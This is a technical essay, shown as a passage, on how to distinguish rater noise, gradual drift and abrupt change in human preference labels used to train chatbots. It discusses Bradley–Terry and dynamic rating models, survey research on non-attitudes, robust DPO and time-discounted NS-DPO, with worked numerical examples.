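# Telling gradual preference drift apart from rater noise and abrupt change

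## Why human preference labels change over time

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. People read two answers to the same question and record which is better, and developers use those records to steer the chatbot towards the kind of answer people prefer. A preference label is one of these recorded judgements, together with the time the rater made it. Labels come in over weeks or months, and a label stream is those labels in order of arrival.

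A rater may compare the same two answers in January and June and choose a different one each time. The answers may be so close that the rater could have picked either on any day. The rater's values may also have changed gradually, or the rater may have abruptly adopted a new standard. The recorded labels look much the same in all three cases, but each case calls for a different use of the old labels.

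### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it for its InstructGPT models. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking supplied several pairwise comparisons. The developers used these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. They trained it so that the answers people preferred tended to score higher than the ones they rejected. They then trained the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. People don't rate answers during this last stage, so a reward model trained on outdated labels pushes the chatbot towards outdated preferences. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook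 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes recipes that add, for example, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus B's. If A leads by 1, the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With no lead it is 0.50, and with a lead of 3 it is about 0.95. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so labels can show that A has gained on B, but not whether A rose or B fell.

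Under this model, even a rater whose scores never change will make inconsistent choices. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the rater will still pick B about one time in four. Raters also differ from one another. The trained labelers on the InstructGPT project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

The formula has no term for time, so a label from last year counts as much as one from yesterday. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls this the stationarity assumption and lists ways it can fail: cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in people's circumstances. Labels can also change because the instructions do. The InstructGPT team rewrote its labelling instructions as the project went on. Labelers put helpfulness first when they judged the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

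Preference labels can also change when the material being judged stays the same. On Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of frozen models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes one annotator who rated a set of images again after six months. The two rounds agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect). The paper attributes the mismatches to the annotator becoming more critical rather than to ambiguous images. This is plausible, but two rounds from one person are weak evidence.

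### Noise, drift and step

To describe change, the scores need dates. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a version of the formula with dated scores, the dynamic Bradley–Terry model. Adding one more term, β, gives the chance of choosing A at time t:

P_t(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β_t·d_t), where d_t = r_A,t − r_B,t

The underlying preference, d_t, is A's lead in score at time t. The multiplier β_t is choice consistency, meaning how closely the rater's choices follow the scores. If A's lead is 1, the chance of choosing A is 0.88 when consistency is 2 and 0.62 when it is 0.5.

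**Rater noise** is variation in the answers while d_t stays the same. On a plot of weekly averages, it usually appears as points scattered around a flat line, and a high week doesn't help predict the next. But if raters grow tired or careless, β_t falls and the line drops towards 0.50, even though nobody's preference has changed.

**Drift** is change in d_t that builds up through many small movements, so the scattered points follow a slope. The slope need not be straight. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes an algorithm for forgetting outdated preferences, assumes a period of fast change after which people settle, which would produce a curve that flattens out.

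**A step** is an abrupt change in which d_t has one value before some moment, called the change point, and another from then on. The plot has two flat bands with a break between them.

Research on machine learning from changing data uses some of these words differently. It calls any change in the source of the data "concept drift", even a sudden one. It doesn't count noise as drift because, as Žliobaitė (2010) explains in *Learning under Concept Drift*, random deviation leaves the source unchanged. The field also distinguishes two kinds of slow change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "incremental" for a smooth change in the source itself and "gradual" for change in which an old source and a new one exist side by side.

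A pool of raters can shift gradually even when each rater changes abruptly. Suppose a hundred people each change their minds overnight, but in different weeks. Each person's labels show a step, while the pool's weekly average climbs smoothly. Whether this counts as drift or as steps depends on whether the developer wants to know the preference of the pool or of each rater. Žliobaitė warns that early in such a change, the few labels from the new source are easy to mistake for noise.

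### A year of labels

Suppose a company collects 100 labels a week for 52 weeks, each comparing a cautious answer with a bolder one. The chance that a rater chooses the cautious answer is 0.60 in the first week and 0.70 in the last. If choice consistency stays at 1, the cautious answer's lead grows from 0.41 to 0.85. The chance may have risen steadily, by about 0.002 a week, or stayed at 0.60 for half the year and jumped to 0.70 in week 27.

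| Week | Chance under a steady climb | Chance under one jump | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 13 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 26 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 27 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 39 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 52 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The company sees only weekly averages, which vary by chance. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.60 and n = 100, this is about 0.05. So even if the preference never moves, about 95% of the weekly averages will fall between 0.50 and 0.70. An average of 0.70 or more occurs by chance about one week in forty, so a year of stable preference should contain roughly one week that looks like the end of the change.

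A weekly movement of 0.002 is about a twenty-fifth of the weekly standard error, too small to detect from one week to the next. The jump of 0.10 is twice the standard error, so one high week after it is weak evidence of a change. Averaging over 26 weeks reduces the standard error to about 0.01, while the two halves of the year differ by 0.10 if the preference jumped and by about 0.05 if it climbed. A full year of data therefore makes it clear that something changed. It is harder to tell whether the preference jumped or climbed, because the two histories never differ by more than 0.05, about one standard error of a single week.

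These figures hold only if the 100 labels are independent, and often they are not. Comparisons taken from the same ranking were strongly correlated in the InstructGPT project, so a stream built from such rankings would vary by more than 0.05.

### Detection, diagnosis and tracking

A developer can do three jobs with a stream of preference labels. Detection means deciding whether the stream has changed. Diagnosis means deciding whether the change was noise, gradual drift or an abrupt change in preference. Tracking means keeping the estimate of the preference current without determining why it changed.

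Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, divide their field along similar lines, into detection (whether a change occurred), understanding (when, how and where) and adaptation (the response). A method can also adapt without detecting a change. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, contrast active methods, which watch for a change and respond once they find one, with passive methods, which update on every new sample without looking for a change.

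In the example, a simple way to track the preference is to average the labels from the latest eight weeks. This average rests on 800 labels, has a standard error of about 0.017, and moves from 0.60 to 0.70 whether the preference climbs or jumps, so its latest value doesn't show which happened. If a detector raises an alarm in week 35, the developer knows that the preference has changed, but the alarm could reflect either a jump in week 27 or a climb since the first week. Khan and Sadaoui note that a new state has to stay stable for some time before anyone can tell it from noise, so detecting a change takes time even when the alarm doesn't identify the type of change.

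Tracking changes in the labels may be enough for a developer who only wants a current estimate of preferences, but deciding what to do with the old labels requires diagnosing why labels changed over time.

### What each mistake costs

Mistaking drift for noise leaves the model out of date. If the company in the example treats the whole year's variation as noise around one fixed preference, it pools all 5,200 labels and gets 0.65 with a standard error of 0.007. Pooling makes this estimate look precise, but it is about seven standard errors below the current value of 0.70.

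Son and colleagues simulated preference changes to measure their effect on training. They switched the source of the preferences partway through a dataset, then trained Llama 2, an open language model, with ordinary methods and with one that gives recent labels more weight. When the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons, the ordinary methods were up to 20% less accurate than the weighted method at predicting current preferences. Under a gradual change, the gap was a little over 10%. The researchers chose the size of the changes, so these results show how large the gap can be but provide little evidence of how often such gaps occur.

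Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from real people in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked 404 participants, over at least three sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They then fitted a model to each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, the model's errors grew with the number of questions since training. This held for three of the four sessions used for training. An outdated model would produce this pattern, although the study spanned only about two weeks.

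Mistaking noise for drift wastes good data. Suppose the true chance was 0.60 all year, but the company thought tastes were changing and kept only the last four weeks of labels. It would discard 92% of its labels, and its standard error would rise from 0.007 to 0.024. The estimate might be 0.58 one month and 0.63 the next, and the chatbot would become bolder and then more cautious even though preferences had not changed. The harm can be small when labels are plentiful. With about 10,000 training comparisons and no change in preference, the time-weighted method of Son and colleagues did as well as the ordinary one.

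Keswani and colleagues also see an ethical problem. They argue that an AI system should follow a person who has reconsidered, but not one who was only tired. Giving recent answers more weight suits a person who has reconsidered, while a training method that tolerates random errors is better for one who was tired.

A developer who mistakes an abrupt change for gradual drift will mix old and new preferences in their estimate. Ten weeks after the jump, an average over the latest 20 weeks uses half old labels and half new ones and gives 0.65, which was not the true value in any week. A developer who knew about the break would use only the ten new weeks and get 0.70, with a standard error of 0.014. A straight line fitted to the whole year ends at about 0.72 and forecasts 0.80 for the middle of the following year, while the actual preference stays at 0.70. If new labelling instructions caused the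 jump, the average describes preferences under neither the old instructions nor the new ones, and the developer may never look for the memo that would have explained the change.

### Four views

People who work with preference labels make different assumptions about why the labels change. Some attribute most inconsistency to noise, because people answer unreliably when the options are close, and they assume a fixed preference until strong evidence shows otherwise. Others think preferences are always changing a little, so they favour methods that track the changes and give old labels less weight. A third group expects long stable periods broken by identifiable events, which makes estimating the change points the main task. The most sceptical think choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, since a change in preference and a change in how consistently raters choose can produce the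 same labels. They think a diagnosis needs other evidence, such as the raters' own reasons.

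## The view that most inconsistency is noise

A rater who picks one answer in January and the other in June may never have had much of a preference between them. The argument that this is the usual explanation starts with political surveys, because pollsters repeatedly asked the same people the same questions long before chatbots existed.

### Converse's coin-flippers

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of an American election study in which interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

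Converse suggested that some people had fixed opinions, while the rest had none and chose more or less at random, often out of politeness to the interviewer. These random answers became known as non-attitudes. Half the people who guess between two answers will repeat their earlier one by luck, so a repeat rate of 65% implies that 30% had a fixed opinion and 70% were guessing (0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65).

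Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, explains why Converse rejected the objection that people had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to balance changes in the other almost exactly. Gradual changes of mind should also have produced more disagreement over a longer gap, but answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart.

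Converse also had a sharper test of whether people who switched sides between the first two interviews were guessing. If they all were, their second answers would not help predict their third, whereas real converts would have kept their new position. He tried this on a question about leaving electricity and housing to private business, which he had picked as the most likely to fit his model. The model predicted a correlation between the second and third answers of 0 for people who had switched and 0.47 for everyone else (1 would be a perfect match). The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. Other questions fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small group who really had changed their minds.

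### Missing opinions or poor questions?

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. Someone with a settled view may still interpret a vague statement differently each time. Achen estimated how much variation this would cause and concluded that it accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency.

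Converse had already replied to part of this argument. The same team had written questions on other subjects that drew stable answers, so he doubted that it had written the unstable ones badly. Independent evidence also shows that people hide a lack of opinion. Smith reports that when a survey offers "don't know" as an option, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Many people who would otherwise have picked a side evidently had little attachment to it. A labelling form that offers only answer A and answer B likewise makes raters pick a side, even if they have no real preference.

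Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer another explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, arguing that most people have reasons for both sides of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. On two questions each asked twice in 1980, six months apart, between 45% and 55% of people gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Question order also affects answers. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% did when first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

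The Bradley–Terry model can easily represent a rater with mixed reasons. If the reasons for answer A win out 70% of the time, the rater behaves as though A had a constant lead of 0.85. A rater with no opinion behaves as though neither answer had a lead. Smith thinks raters fall on a continuum from firm attitudes to none.

The dispute affects what a developer should fix. Clearer instructions would help if the question is vague, but they can't supply an opinion that a rater doesn't have. But Smith points out that the critics who blamed the questions dismissed real changes of opinion just as Converse did. Zaller and Feldman caution that two interviews can't separate change from random fluctuation, but add that studies with three and five interviews point strongly to fluctuation.

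### Repeated ratings of chatbot answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this argument to chatbot training. They complain that developers have spent years refining how they combine preference labels without checking whether the labels record preferences. They accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they worry about judgements of harm, political neutrality and other contested matters.

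The researchers examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two texts were, with 1 as a perfect match. They then collected pairs that the same person had scored and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. By this test, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

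These shares are poor estimates of noise. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved the same chatbot answer. In the others, the answers differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The result also depends on the choice of pairs. A robustness check on a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gave 54.9%.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in severity. One of those four, for example, pairs a question about how a school records grades with a broader one about pupils' personal details. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more severe.

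Their stricter count is more useful. It includes 78 inconsistent cases (11.6%), of which 47 are gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and 31 are cases in which a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. The two wordings may not be fully equivalent, though, since raters scored the first 15 points higher on average.

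The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a person scored an identical answer from the same model on different occasions. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted these cases by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no plausible basis for a preference) | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
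| Constructed preference (assembled on the spot from whatever stood out) | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

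Forty-four cases are a small sample for a general claim about human feedback. The researchers chose them because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often people repeat their scores. Eighteen were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and the researchers classed all 18 as non-attitudes. Only four concerned contested values, and they classed none of those as non-attitudes. They also used the type of content to choose the category, which partly guarantees this pattern. The evidence for missing preferences is therefore strongest for small talk and weakest for the value judgements that prompted the research.

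Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict. For each PluriHarms rater, they compared the spread of scores within a topic, such as privacy, with the spread in random selections of that rater's scores. They treated a high ratio as a sign of unstable judgement. Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than raters above it. In simulated panels of five raters, filtering out the high-ratio raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed count in the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only low-ratio raters voted and for 11 when only high-ratio raters did.

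If the ratio measures noise, that noise is biased towards leniency and won't average out. But the ratio never compares two judgements of the same item, so a rater who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will have a wide spread and look inconsistent, while one who gives every privacy question a 95 will look reliable. The 18.6% figure shows that the verdict depends on which raters a developer keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether keeping the low-ratio raters would produce a better reward model.

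They also answer six objections. The first is that richer statistical models could absorb the inconsistency, and they reply that a missing preference needs different treatment from one that varies with wording. The second is that errors average out over many labels, which they say isn't true of errors that lean in one direction. In response to concerns about cost, they estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They reject carelessness as the main cause because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. They concede more to the last two objections, which are that human feedback may matter less as training methods change and that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they harm finished models.

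None of the six objections is that the raters had changed their minds.

### Noise that pushes in one direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe another way noise could remain after averaging. They suggest that people who label under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their labels would then reflect their state as well as the quality of the answers. This still counts as noise if the same people, once rested, would choose as they did before.

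If a fraction f of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing answer A by δ, the average chance rises from p to p + fδ. For example, if strain affects 20% of labels and shifts them by 0.15, the average moves by 0.03. Collecting more labels won't reduce that shift. A year's pool of 5,200 labels has a standard error of 0.007, so the shift would be about four standard errors and would look like a well-established preference.

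Shared working conditions make the error harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and their answers have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

Noise of this kind could easily be mistaken for drift. If strain raised a rater's probability of choosing the cautious answer by 0.15, and the share of labels given under strain grew from zero to two-thirds over a year, the overall probability of that answer would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 without any change in what the raters prefer when rested. To detect such noise, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for shifts within a working session, and for shifts in many raters at once when workloads or instructions change. Their idea would lose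 support if the labels were stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions.

So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling, and the paper contains no rater data. The proposed pilot study would measure only the style of chatbots' answers, so it couldn't establish that the raters' state caused that style.

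### Correcting for flipped labels

If errors are random and the developer knows how often they occur, a correction is possible. The simplest model gives every label the same chance, ε, of pointing the wrong way. When the true chance of preferring A is p, the share of labels favouring A will be

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.70 and ε = 0.10, q is 0.66. Random flips pull q towards 0.50, but they don't turn an underlying majority for A into a majority for B as long as ε is below 0.5.

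Chowdhury and colleagues built this model into training in 2024. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO gives each comparison a loss, a penalty that grows as the chatbot leans towards the rejected answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the corrected loss of their version, robust DPO:

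L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(A over B) − ε · L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(A over B) is the ordinary loss for a label that favours A, and L(B over A) is the loss if that label were reversed. With ε = 0.10, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. Over many labels, the contributions of the flipped ones cancel, leaving on average the loss that clean labels would have given. However, the corrected loss is more sensitive to each individual label. At ε = 0.40 the weights are 3 and −2, and at 0.50, where the labels contain no information, the formula divides by zero.

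According to the guide, values of ε between 0.05 and 0.20 cover most real annotation noise. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would imply an ε of about 0.16 if every disagreement came from random flips around one shared verdict.

*CompassDPO* (2026) tested robust DPO on a safety dataset with up to 30% of the labels reversed. Robust DPO lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary DPO, but its performance still fell noticeably at the higher reversal rates. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces robust DPO's single flip rate with one that depends on the content and the two answers. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), methods that assumed some labels were wrong lost accuracy when all the labels were right.

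The flip-rate model has no term for time, so a developer who uses it can mistake a change of mind for error. Suppose a rater firmly prefers A for the first 80% of their labels and firmly prefers B for the rest. A developer who pools the labels and assumes a flip rate of ε = 0.20 will calculate the rater's true chance of preferring A as (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 1, even though the rater now prefers B.

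### Telling a guess from a changed mind

If inconsistency is pure noise, disagreement between two answers should not grow with the time between them; we would not expect this if preferences changed. Converse tested this by comparing two-year and four-year gaps. If a rater independently chooses A with probability p each time, two answers will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.60, this is 0.48 whether the answers are a day or a year apart.

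If the probability moves from p to q, an early answer and a late one will disagree more often than two answers from the same period do, on average across the two periods, by (q − p)². A complete reversal from 0.90 to 0.10 raises disagreement from 18% to 82%, but a move from 0.60 to 0.70 raises it only from 45% to 46%. Even if the developer knew the 45% exactly, it would take about 10,000 repeated comparisons for that difference to reach two standard errors. A steady rate of disagreement is therefore good evidence against widespread reversals but weak evidence against a small drift.

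Some evidence suggests that inconsistency isn't purely noise. For example, in the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, prediction errors grew for the least stable participants. We can't tell from the PRISM repeats whether inconsistency in chatbot ratings is just noise, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how much time passed between them.

A deeper difficulty is that Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference. They measure it by the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer, and they take a share near 0.5 on two-way choices as a sign of guessing. They advise excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. Suppose a rater compares 20 pairs of answers in January, thinks hard about what makes an answer good, and reverses 10 of those choices in June. This rater also scores 0.5, despite having firm preferences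 on both occasions. A developer who followed the advice would discard or down-weight the rater's labels, and would mistake a change of mind for the lack of a preference.

Converse avoided this problem by interviewing people a third time. Someone who was guessing and switched sides is as likely as not to switch back, while someone who changed their mind will usually keep the new view. A researcher with only two ratings of an answer can't check for this.

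## The view that preferences drift and should be tracked

Chess federations faced a version of this problem long before chatbot ratings existed. A player's strength changes over the years, and the federation wants to know how strong the player is now. Glickman (1993), in *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, considered two simple methods. Rating players only on their latest tournaments discards useful information from earlier ones. Pooling every game gives a result from years ago as much weight as one from last week. Glickman preferred a compromise in which old games count for less than new ones, and thought that how much less should be estimated from the data.

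People who want to track preferences accept that labels are noisy, but they expect the underlying preference to move as well. Son and colleagues mention new information, changes in who is doing the rating, and social influence as likely causes. On this view, a developer needn't prove that a preference has moved before allowing for it, because losing a little precision does less harm than using an outdated model.

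### Scores that wander

Glickman's model has two parts. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of each result from the players' current scores, and a second equation describes how a score changes from one period to the next:

r_A,t+1 = r_A,t + e_t, where e_t is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation s

Statisticians call this a random walk. Each comparison gives information about the scores, and uncertainty about them grows between comparisons. The fitting method is closely related to the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy readings. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, trace a similar model of sports tournaments to Fahrmeir and Tutz (1994).

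The larger s is, the faster older labels lose weight in the estimate of the current lead. In the earlier example, a company collected 100 labels a week while the cautious answer's lead grew by 0.44 over a year. A random walk with s = 0.062 per week would typically move about that far in a year. At that value of s, the latest week gets about 25% of the weight, and each earlier week gets about three-quarters as much as the week after it. If s is ten times smaller, the latest week eventually gets only 3%. If s is zero, every week counts equally, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

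Earlier users of such models typically assumed that they knew s or could estimate it well in advance. Glickman treated s as unknown and estimated it from the results. Supporters of tracking can therefore partly answer people who attribute apparent drift to noise, because an estimate of s close to zero would be evidence that the preference is not changing.

A model with a constant s suits drift better than jumps. In *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, Glickman (2001) points out that such a model makes no allowance for sudden changes. The paper's model instead lets the typical size of the movements vary over time.

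Many rating systems use methods that need less computation. The Elo system, which the World Chess Federation uses, adjusts a player's rating after each game in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) notes that Elo follows changes in strength only as a by-product of this rule. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) offers a fast approximation to the full model for populations of tens of thousands of players. These shortcuts seem to reduce accuracy somewhat. Coulom fitted a time-varying Bradley–Terry model to players' whole histories and got better predictions than Elo, two other popular rating systems, and methods that simply give older games less weight.

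### Smoothing over time

Bong and colleagues assume only that the chance of each result changes smoothly, with a limit on how fast it can change, rather than assuming a random walk. To estimate the scores on each date of interest, they weight every comparison by how close it is to that date and then fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the weighted data.

The weights come from a curve called a kernel, and its width, the bandwidth, controls the amount of smoothing. With a bell-shaped kernel and a four-week bandwidth, a label from four weeks away counts 61% as much as one from the date itself, and a label from eight weeks away counts 14% as much. Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out one comparison at a time and checking how well the rest predict it.

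Smoothing helps most when data are sparse. If an item wins all its comparisons on one date, the ordinary model can't assign it a finite score, but smoothing can if the item lost a comparison on a neighbouring date. However, smoothed estimates improve more slowly as data are added. Halving the error takes about four times as much data for a fixed preference, while Bong and colleagues' error bound implies about eight times as much for one that changes smoothly.

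They tested the method on simulated data with 50 items, 50 dates and one comparison of every pair on each date. Their estimated rankings were off by 2.29 places on average, compared with 3.75 for a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each date separately. When the simulated choices didn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the errors were 5.48 and 10.70 places. Predictions of individual results hardly improved in either case. Borrowing data from neighbouring dates therefore gave more accurate rankings than using one date alone, but the tests don't show that a moving preference fits better than a fixed one, because they didn't compare the method with a model that pooled all 50 dates.

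The method is also better at estimating past preferences than the current ones a developer needs. For a date in the middle of the record, it uses labels from before and after, so when a preference is rising steadily, the lower earlier values and higher later values roughly cancel out. For the latest date, it has only earlier labels, so the estimate lags behind.

### Discounting old labels in chatbot training

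Son and colleagues brought tracking to chatbots with non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), the time-weighted training method whose results appeared earlier. It modifies ordinary DPO, which derives an answer's score from the chatbot itself:

score of A = τ · ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)]

Here π(A) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer A, π_ref(A) is the same probability for a reference copy from before this stage of training, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. A's lead is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.14, and the model predicts that people choose A 53% of the time.

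Ordinary DPO adds up a loss of −ln P for every label, where P is the predicted chance of the choice that the rater made. NS-DPO multiplies each loss by a weight that depends on the label's age:

L = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · (−ln P)

T is the present and t is the period in which the rater gave the label. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label from the latest period has a weight of 1, one from 14 periods earlier has a weight of about 0.5, and one from 50 periods earlier has a weight of 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

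Son and colleagues don't specify how preferences move. They assume a variation budget, B, which limits the total distance:

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

θ_t is the list of d numbers that determines the scores in period t. Any path is acceptable if its total length stays within B. In the year-long example, the lead moves 0.44 whether it climbs or jumps, so both histories use the same budget. A lead that rose by 0.44 and then fell back would use 0.88.

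The budget determines the discount:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d·T))

For one number tracked over 52 weeks with a budget of 0.44, γ is 0.91. Quadrupling the budget lowers γ to 0.82, so the method discounts old data faster when the budget allows for more movement.

With this discount, Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, which here means how far the trained chatbot falls short of the best possible one, judged by current preferences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order d·B^(1/2)·n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual bounds for fixed preferences. If the budget B doubles, keeping the bound the same takes four times as many labels. The proof splits the error into a learning part, which comes from the limited number of noisy labels, and a tracking part, which arises because raters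 gave the older labels under different preferences.

The theorem covers a simplified chatbot whose answer probabilities depend on d fixed features. It requires labels from every period and a record that is long compared with the method's memory. With a budget of zero, the formula would give an error of zero, which can't be right for a finite number of noisy labels.

### What a discount costs

Discounting older labels reduces the effective amount of data behind an estimate. Over a long record, an average with discount γ has the same variance as a plain average over (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) periods, and the mean age of its data is γ/(1 − γ) periods. For γ = 0.95, these are 39 and 19 periods.

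The table applies this to a company that has collected 100 labels a week for a long time. The chance that a rater chooses the cautious answer is now about 0.70. The lag column is calculated as if this chance had been rising by 0.002 a week, and the last column as if it had jumped.

| Weekly discount | Equivalent weeks of labels | Mean age (weeks) | Standard error | Lag on a steady climb | Weeks to close half the gap after a jump |
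|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 4 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 19 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 14 |

If the preference is stable, a discount of 0.95 is the best of the three because it has the smallest standard error. If the preference is climbing, that small standard error is misleading, because the estimate is too low by about five standard errors. A discount of 0.80 gives a noisier estimate with a much smaller lag.

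A sliding window, which keeps recent labels at full weight and drops the rest, involves the same trade-off. A 39-week window has the same standard error as a discount of 0.95 and the same lag on a steady climb, but the two respond differently to a jump. Ten weeks after a jump, the labels collected since then have 40% of the weight under the discount and 26% in the window. After 39 weeks, the window contains only new labels, while the discounted average still gives 14% of its weight to old ones.

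### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated every preference change in their experiments. None of the tests used dated labels from people whose preferences had moved.

The simplest test used artificial data, with 20 comparisons in each of 100 periods. The preferences stayed fixed for 33 periods, changed smoothly over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the final preferences correctly with any discount from 0.50 to 0.97. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window was about as accurate as NS-DPO but took more training and was more sensitive to its setting, the number of periods it covered. It did best at about 33, the length of the final stable stretch.

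Son and colleagues trained Llama 2 in the other tests. One used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions on world issues with answers from many countries. The simulated raters began with American opinions and moved gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, while methods that ignored time reached about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference to ordinary DPO.

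For the UltraFeedback dataset, which contains prompts and candidate answers, two automatic scorers stood in for human raters. One supplied the early labels, and the other took over at period 51, 66 or 81 of 100. The researchers also varied the share of comparisons on which the scorers disagreed, from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% throughout, whereas ordinary DPO failed to learn the new preferences when disagreement was high. When the scorers disagreed on 70% or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. NS-DPO has an advantage after a late switch because it gives recent labels more weight. If the second scorer takes over at period 81, it supplies only 20% of the labels, but a discount of 0.95 gives those labels about 65% of the weight.

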